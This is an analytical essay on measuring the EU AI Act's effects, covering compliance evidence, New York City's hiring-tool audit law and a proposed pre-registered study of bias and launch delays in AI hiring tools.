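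Venture funding is a particularly unstable outcome measure because a few deals dominate it. Mega-deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* One large deal can therefore look like the effect of a policy change. The results also depend on which countries count as Europe. Infrastructure companies took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but a single entry in the data accounts for most of that, and their share falls to 28% when only EU members are included. The number of companies that raise money is a steadier measure than the total they raise.

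The Act also has some influence in the US. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, most often in the US. If the Act reduced some activity by 10% in the EU and by 4% in the US, comparing the two would show a reduction of only about 6%.

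### Why a null result proves so little

The Act could delay launches without changing investment, so a study that finds no change in investment does not rule out delay. Investment usually comes years before a launch. A start-up could raise the same amount as before, spend more of it on lawyers and release its product six months later. Compliance costs could also raise investment, because companies would need more money to reach the market. Launch dates, which GovAI used, measure delay more directly.

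Stable investment isn't evidence of safety, because investors may keep funding a hiring tool whether its error rate rises, falls or stays the same. Opponents of the Act likewise can't treat a fall in investment as evidence that the public lost anything, because some of the money may have left products that would have done more harm than good.

Small numbers add to the uncertainty. Suppose that regulators approved 30 AI devices a year in the EU for three years before the announcement, and that the Act then reduced approvals by a fifth over the next three years. The totals would be 90 before and 72 after. Chance alone could produce a difference of 25 between two such periods, so a study would probably report no significant change even though the Act had reduced approvals. A study that finds no significant change should therefore report the largest fall that its data can't rule out.

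### What compliance is expected to cost

The Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification, or roughly 5 to 9% of the system's value in total. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which is critical of the Act, puts the initial cost at €320,000–600,000 for a company with 50 workers that makes one high-risk tool, and up to €150,000 a year after that.

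These estimates differ by a factor of at least 20, but they measure different things. The Commission's figure is the cost per system for a company that already has much of the necessary organisation. The study behind the proposal put the cost of setting up a quality management system from nothing at €193,000–330,000. That is at most €33,000 per product for a company with ten high-risk products, but a company with one product bears the full cost on that product. Makers of medical devices already need such a system under device law, so the Act should add much less to their costs than to those of a firm that sells hiring software.

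The total cost also depends on how many systems count as high-risk. The Commission expected between 5 and 15%, according to FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere*, but nearly a third of EU AI start-ups in one study thought that their systems would qualify. At the same cost per system, the total more than triples if a third of systems are high-risk instead of a tenth. Founders who wrongly believe that the high-risk rules cover them may still pay a lawyer or drop the product. These are effects of the Act, although clearer guidance could prevent them.

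All of these are forecasts, made before any provider had to complete an assessment. Careful companies should have spent money on compliance by now, because EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk duties only on 7 May 2026, less than three months before the original deadline, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Those companies' accounts would be better evidence than another forecast, but only the spending caused by the Act should be counted, because many companies would have tested their products and kept records anyway.

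Survey results are more alarming than the investment data. FII Institute cites a survey of over 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays and a third had removed features to comply with rules. The Act's high-risk duties can't have caused these delays directly. Firms may have delayed some launches in anticipation of those duties and others because of laws already in force, such as data protection law. The survey also groups the EU with the UK, so it includes firms the Act doesn't cover.

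Another survey, by the trade association ACT, found that 85% of small technology firms in the EU and UK reported cost savings, compared with 91% in the US. The median savings were 8.9% and 10.7%, respectively. The gap was wider among firms with fewer than ten employees, with 60% reporting savings in the EU and UK and 76% in the US. Regulation could explain some of these differences, but so could earlier adoption of AI by American firms, and the survey data can't separate the two effects.

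### Documented and actual compliance

Most evidence on compliance so far concerns documents, but a company can comply on paper without changing its product. It can also make changes to it without mentioning the law.

In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for mentions of the Act. Of more than 4.2 million cards, the pages where users describe their work, 1,394 mentioned it, or about one in 3,000. Mentions were even rarer in users' discussions and in the messages that record changes to files. About four-fifths of the cards that mentioned the Act contained a claim of compliance or a statement about who was responsible, often in a sentence or two. Many owners passed the responsibility to whoever used the model, and few explained how they had complied.

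Such a low share doesn't show that most people on the platform are breaking the law, because many of the files are experiments, copies or demonstrations that the Act barely regulates. If only 20,000 of the cards belonged to projects with real duties, 1,394 would be about 7% of them. A provider could also publish every document that the Act requires without naming the Act, so checking for the required content would be a better test. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 11,682 popular datasets, in which only 3.5% of the cards described where the data came from.

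Their work also shows that an automatic count would have been unreliable. Two people read all 3,332 search results and kept 1,567. Many of the others contained "AIA", which is an abbreviation of the Act's name but also the code for Arosi, a language. Users alleged a violation in 15 of the 41 discussions that mentioned the Act, but a single user had started ten of these, and others reported that user as spam in three. A rise in complaints on such a platform could therefore come from one person.

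Companies can use free online compliance checkers to find out their duties under the Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They entered six invented cases, including a spam filter and a tool that screens CVs, into eight of the checkers and collected 48 reports. The reports usually gave a risk level and a list of duties, but they often failed to establish whether the user was the system's provider or a company using it, two roles with different duties under the Act. The advice often repeated the law instead of naming a concrete step, and the tools covered data governance and cybersecurity less consistently than risk levels.

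Tao and colleagues warn that the checkers may create a "false sense of compliance". Their study did not follow any companies that used the checkers, so nobody knows how often bad advice led to a worse product. One checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Providers will assess most high-risk systems themselves, so a checker's mistaken report could end up in an official declaration. A researcher who counted declarations would then record the company as compliant.

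Some companies may not try to comply. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews with people from companies and civil society groups, and a workshop with 15 participants. The responses it identifies include "vague compliance", "calculated non-compliance", avoiding high-risk products and positioning a product to reduce its exposure to the rules. Some participants also saw compliance as a competitive advantage. The researchers chose participants to represent different kinds of organisation, so the interviews show that these responses exist but not how common they are. A study should try to record each response separately, because a company that ignores the Act has neither delayed its product nor made it safer.

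Signatures on a voluntary code are a similar kind of evidence. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they meet their duties under the Act. By August, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed it, Meta had refused, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Selection is a problem here, as it is with the code on marking AI-generated content, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published their own safety policies before this code existed. Meta still has to obey the Act even though it did not sign the code.

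Changed products are harder to find. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found one on Hugging Face, where the owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 announced that they had withdrawn both, partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements". The owners also wanted to simplify their range, so the Act may only have brought forward a decision they would have made anyway.

Even if the Act caused the withdrawal, it is unclear whether the withdrawal reduced harm, because people who had already downloaded the models could keep using them and others could switch to a newer generator. The survey's reports of removed features are also hard to interpret, because the features may have been dangerous or useful.

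## Designing a study of the AI Act's high-risk rules before they apply

For AI hiring tools, researchers can still collect the kind of harm data that the early studies lacked and that can't be collected afterward. The Act's duties for these tools begin on 2 December 2027, which leaves about a year to record how the tools treat applicants before the duties apply. New York City has regulated hiring tools since 2023, but researchers can learn little from its law because they lack such records.

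### New York City's bias-audit law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Because the test must come before use, the law is the closest precedent for the AI Act's rules on hiring. The auditor works out what share of each sex and ethnic group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

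For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 for the audits and applicant notices that New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that carry a lot of weight in decisions, and each employer decides how much weight to give a tool. One employer may therefore need an audit when another using the same software doesn't. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

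The published audits were also probably the more favorable ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. A low ratio can be used as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost an employer far more than the city's fine.

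*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that 53% of the 116 audits published by November 2024 had at least one ratio below 0.8. This may not conflict with the earlier result, in which nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were low. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if 2.3% of ratios are low, about half of all reports of that size will contain at least one by chance. A campaigner could therefore truthfully say that half of the audits showed possible bias, while an employer could say that 98% of the ratios were fine.

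New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by state auditors, who found at least 17 potential problems in 32 published audits. The city had checked the same 32 and found one problem. When the state auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department.

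*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that some employers gave up the tools in response to New York City's law, even though nobody was enforcing it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it still used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Any fall in biased decisions by software could therefore be partly due to employers using the software less. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

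### Stating the effect

A study of the AI Act should estimate how many extra months EU employers wait for new hiring tools because of the duties that begin in December 2027, and how much those duties change the number of unfair rejections per 1,000 applications. Both effects are differences from what would have happened if the duties had not begun.

It is safer to study every hiring tool that employers in the EU are using, whether or not the rule applies to it yet, than only the tools that had to pass the new assessment. Providers can influence which tools have to pass. Including every tool measures the law's effect on applicants, although the exempt older tools will make the measured effect smaller.

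Suppose tools unfairly reject 20 applicants per 1,000, and the assessment halves this. If complying tools handle 40% of applications after two years, the average falls only from 20 to 16. Detecting a fall of 4 takes about six times as many tools as detecting a fall of 10. If the change in each tool's rate typically varies by 10 per 1,000, the study needs nearly 100 tools in each group instead of 16. Two years of data may therefore be enough to measure delay but not to detect a safety improvement unless it is large.

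### Listing the products

The unit of analysis should be a feature, such as automatic ranking of applicants, because a provider can sell the same recruitment software everywhere but switch off the ranking in Europe. For each feature, researchers should record when it was first used anywhere, when it launched in the EU, the UK and the US, its version number, the purpose the provider claims for it, and who named the cause of any delay. They should keep cancelled features on the list.

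Researchers should save copies of providers' web pages now and ask providers to keep a working copy of every version they release, because this evidence can be lost, as it was in New York. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of the audits there. Employers often posted the 2024 audit at the same web address as the 2023 one, which overwrote the older audit. Without version numbers, nobody could tell whether a changed impact ratio meant a better tool, a different tool or different applicants.

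Those copies would also help researchers account for changes made in anticipation of the rules. Careful providers may have improved their tools for the original August 2026 deadline, and a study with a 2027 baseline would miss those improvements. Running the same test on a 2024 version would show how much the tools had already changed, though some of the change would have come from ordinary progress.

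The EU database will eventually list tools that their providers claim are not high-risk. But under the 2026 amendment, these providers no longer have to enter the grounds for the claim or the member states where the tool is on sale, so researchers will have to collect both themselves.

### Measuring harm and use before the deadline

Researchers can measure bias in a hiring tool without waiting for complaints. They write pairs of CVs that differ only in a signal of sex or ethnic origin, such as the name, and submit both to a test vacancy in a consenting employer's account, so no real applicant is affected. The harm rate is the number of pairs per 1,000 in which the tool rejects only the CV from the disadvantaged group, minus the number in which it rejects only the other CV. Subtracting removes the random inconsistency that affects both groups equally.

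Suppose that in 5,000 pairs of CVs a tool rejects only the woman's CV 160 times and only the man's 60 times. The gap is 20 per 1,000 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 26. Once the researchers have access, repeating the test costs little, so they could run it every month from February to November 2027. The ten results per tool would show whether the gap was already changing differently in the groups of tools being compared.

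The study should report the size of the gap instead of the number of tools that cross a threshold. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which audits individual decisions in a similar way, found that a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another.

Changing a name does not reveal every kind of bias. A tool that marks down career breaks will reject more women even if it ignores names, so some pairs should differ in a career break or a foreign degree. Employers' real data would show more, but they are often incomplete, and 83% of the New York audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 women and half of the men, giving women a reported impact ratio of 0.8, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women, the tool selected between 40 and 90 of 150 women, and the ratio could be anywhere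 from 0.53 to 1.2.

The 2026 amendment makes better data possible by letting employers that use AI tools process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Researchers could therefore start with the paired CVs and use real records only for what the pairs can't show.

Researchers also need a baseline for exposure, measured as the number of applications each tool screens per month in each country. They need another for the share of harm that authorities hear about, because some cases of discrimination by a hiring tool will count as serious incidents. Researchers could copy the New York auditors and submit test complaints in every member state twice a year, with the authorities' agreement. The results would show how much of any rise in complaints comes from better detection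 rather than more harm.

### Choosing comparisons

#### The United Kingdom

The UK has data protection law similar to the EU's and no AI Act, which makes it the best market to compare with the EU when measuring delay. But the two are becoming less similar, because the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened restrictions on automated decisions. A longer wait in the EU could be partly due to that change.

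Spillover makes the UK a much worse comparison for harm, since many providers sell British employers the same version they sell to employers in the EU. The Act's amended text, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers and users outside the EU when a system's output is used inside it, so a London recruiter who screens applicants for a Dublin office may have to comply. Spillover can hide delay too, if providers postpone a launch in both markets.

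#### Providers with no EU customers

Providers that sell only outside the EU have little reason to follow the Act, so they are a better comparison for harm. They are likely to be smaller and may have worse tools, but difference-in-differences allows for that if harm in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the Act. Some may be planning to enter the EU and preparing for its rules, so researchers should ask about such plans in early 2027 and exclude those firms before seeing any results.

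American providers are also regulated. Besides New York's law, there is an Illinois law that took effect on 1 January 2026, which requires notices about AI in employment decisions and bans its discriminatory use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). If these laws make American tools safer, a comparison with those tools will understate the effect of the EU's rule.

#### Tools just outside the high-risk definition

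Software that only schedules interviews comes from the same companies and faces the same economy as software that ranks applicants, but it is generally not subject to the same duties. Comparing the two is difficult because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider can rewrite the description to avoid the duties without changing the software, much as employers in New York could decide that their tools were out of scope.

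Providers could distort the result in either direction by relabelling their tools as not high-risk. If the providers of the most biased tools are the most likely to do this, the regulated group will seem to improve and the unregulated group to get worse, even though no tool has changed. If the relabelled tools are simple and fairly harmless, the remaining regulated tools will look worse. Researchers can prevent both errors by classifying every tool in early 2027 according to what it does and keeping it in that group whatever the provider later claims.

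Scheduling software also can't reject anyone, so it has no comparable harm rate. It is useful mainly for comparing launch dates, but that comparison would overstate the delay to ranking tools if providers moved engineers to scheduling tools.

#### AI inside regulated products

The duties for AI inside products such as medical devices start in August 2028, eight months after those for hiring tools, so these products could serve as a comparison group during the gap. But their makers will already be preparing for the rule, which could bias the comparison. If they rush products out before the deadline, launches in the comparison group will rise and hiring tools will look more delayed than they are. If they hold products back while they wait for guidance, hiring tools will look less delayed than they are.

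The comparison is also becoming harder to interpret, because the 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and the Commission must decide by August 2027 which duties to limit for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. The window is also only eight months, so this comparison can only be a secondary check.

#### Tools already on the market

Comparing new tools with older ones, which the transitional rules exempt until their design changes significantly, would probably give the wrong answer.

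Suppose providers plan to launch 100 tools in early 2028. Half of them would unfairly reject 10 applicants per 1,000 and the other half 30, for an average of 20. The rule improves none of them, but the providers of 30 of the worse tools bring their launches forward to escape it. Those tools have a rate of 30, while the 70 launched after the deadline average 15.7. Comparing the two groups makes it appear that the rule cut harm almost in half. The average across all 100 tools, whenever they launched, is still 20, which correctly shows no change.

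The exemption can also affect the old tools. A provider that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to avoid redesigning its software, including in ways that would make it fairer. If old tools stagnate because of the rule, new ones will compare well with them even though the rule has done some harm.

It is unclear how much change ends the exemption for software that is updated every week. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises the test as substantial modification. The Act defines that term partly by whether the provider planned for the change in its initial conformity assessment, but exempt tools never had one. Researchers should therefore record every update rather than rely on the provider's view of which were significant. They should also track separately the tools intended for public authorities, which lose the exemption in August 2030.

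### Twenty-seven countries, one law

The EU's 27 member states do not give a study of the Act 27 independent tests, because the duties start everywhere on the same day and many providers sell one version across the whole bloc. If a large provider fixes its ranking tool, that one change can lower the harm rate in all 27 countries at once.

Statisticians adjust for this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that the countries have in common. The number of independent countries that would give the same precision is

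n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If half of the variation is shared across countries, 27 countries provide only as much information as about 1.9 independent ones (27 / (1 + 26 × 0.5)). A standard analysis that treats them as 27 independent observations would make the results look far more certain than they are.

If a recession or a much better AI model reaches the whole EU in early 2028, no formula can separate its effects from the Act's. Researchers can use differences in how soon national authorities begin to enforce the rules. But countries that start late may have weaker administrations in general, and the Act lets member states keep or pass laws that give workers more protection. The most convincing evidence inside the EU would come from differences that authorities create by lottery.

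### What authorities could randomise

A national authority can randomly choose which providers to inspect, help or write to first, since it can't reach them all at once, but it can't exempt half of them from an EU regulation.

An authority with 200 providers could inspect 50 at random every six months. The last 50 would wait 18 months and serve as a comparison until then. People who don't know which providers have been inspected could submit paired CVs to test whether inspection reduced bias. California's random safety inspections of workplaces are a good precedent, and a rare case of one experiment measuring both harm and cost. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in 2012 that 409 inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than 409 similar ones that the state had not picked, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. AI providers waiting for an inspection may prepare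 for it, which would make the measured effect too small.

The New York audit shows that an official review can miss most of the problems. In Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to change pollution audits for a random group of factories. Auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and sometimes checked by a second team. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Authorities could similarly have a second team repeat a random sample of AI Act inspections.

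A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a product under an authority's supervision before launch. Each member state must have an AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or with others. The UK's financial regulator opened the first financial sandbox in 2016, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the firms it admitted raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms outside. That doesn't show how much the sandbox helped, because the regulator chose firms it considered innovative and ready to test, and investors may have liked them for the same reasons. The study also measured funding, not harm to customers. If more developers of hiring tools apply than an AI sandbox can take, a lottery among the eligible ones would keep the regulator's choices from skewing the comparison. Researchers could then compare how long winners and losers take to launch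 and how biased their tools are.

An authority could send detailed guidance to a random half of the providers and to the rest six months later. If the first half launch sooner, part of the delay came from uncertainty rather than from the duties themselves. Providers and their lawyers will share useful advice, so the comparison would probably understate the benefit of the guidance.

These experiments estimate the effects of enforcing and explaining the rule. Learning what would have happened without the rule still requires the outside comparisons. But an assessment that providers write themselves may have little effect if nobody checks it, so the effect of checking is a large part of what a government needs to know.

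### Placebo tests

A placebo test looks for an effect where there should be none. If it finds one, something other than the rule is producing the result.

- Submit the same CV twice. The gap should be zero, and any consistent difference means that the test is faulty.
- Pretend that the duties began in October 2024. A change in launch dates at that point would suggest that the EU was already on a different path.
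- Repeat the analysis for the original start date, 2 August 2026. A change here would be a sign of anticipation, not of a faulty method.
- Compare launch dates for ordinary payroll software from the same providers. If it arrives later in the EU too, the cause is probably wider than the AI Act.
- Pretend that each comparison country adopted the Act, as Tomić and Dragičević did for patents, but use at least 19 countries so that a p-value of 5% is possible.

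### Fixing the analysis in advance

This much data allows hundreds of slightly different analyses, and some of them will support whichever answer a researcher prefers. The researchers should therefore publish their plan and code before the duties begin, after testing the code on invented data. A digital industry association and an anti-discrimination group should both sign the plan, so that neither can reject the method after seeing the result.

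| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Publish the list of tools, classify them by function, start saving versions and web pages |
| February–November 2027 | Test every tool monthly with paired CVs, and record use |
| June 2027 | Publish the analysis plan |
| August 2027 | Start the sandbox lotteries |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin |
| 2028–2029 | Continue the monthly tests, and inspect providers in random order |
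| Early 2030 | Publish the main results, covering two years |
| After August 2030 | Add tools used by public authorities |

The plan should name one main comparison for each outcome. For delay, this would be the wait for each feature in the EU relative to the UK, before and after the deadline. For harm, it would be the change in the harm rate for providers that sell in the EU, relative to those that don't. The other comparisons are checks, and the researchers should report them all, even if their results conflict.

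The plan must also define what counts as a change. For example, the harm rate could count as down if it falls by at least a fifth and the confidence interval for the change excludes zero. It would count as flat if the interval excludes a fall of a fifth. The delay could count as long if its whole confidence interval is above three extra months, and short if the whole interval is below. Any other result would be inconclusive. These thresholds are judgements, so both sides should accept them in advance.

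### Reading the result

The first two rows of the table would support the rule's defenders on safety, and the last row would support its critics. Each result has another possible explanation that researchers need to check before drawing either conclusion.

| Harm rate | Delay | Most likely reading | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Short | The rule made tools safer at little cost in access | Did providers drop the jobs or languages in which their tools did worst? |
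| Down | Long | The rule made tools safer and delayed them | What did employers use while they waited? |
| Flat | Short | The rule changed documents more than products | Did providers comply, and did tools outside the EU improve as well? |
| Flat | Long | The rule only delayed deployment | Did another law cause the delay, and are most tools in use still exempt? |

If the rules lower the harm rate but cause a long delay, whether they reduce harm overall depends on how employers choose candidates without the new tool. Suppose a tool would screen a million applications a year, and the rules delay it by six months but lower its rate from 20 unfair rejections per 1,000 applications to 16. If human recruiters unfairly reject 30 per 1,000, the delay causes 5,000 extra unfair rejections. The safer tool then prevents 4,000 a year, so it takes 15 months after launch to offset them. If recruiters unfairly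 reject only 10 per 1,000, the delay itself prevents 5,000. The study should therefore send the same paired CVs to employers that don't use AI.
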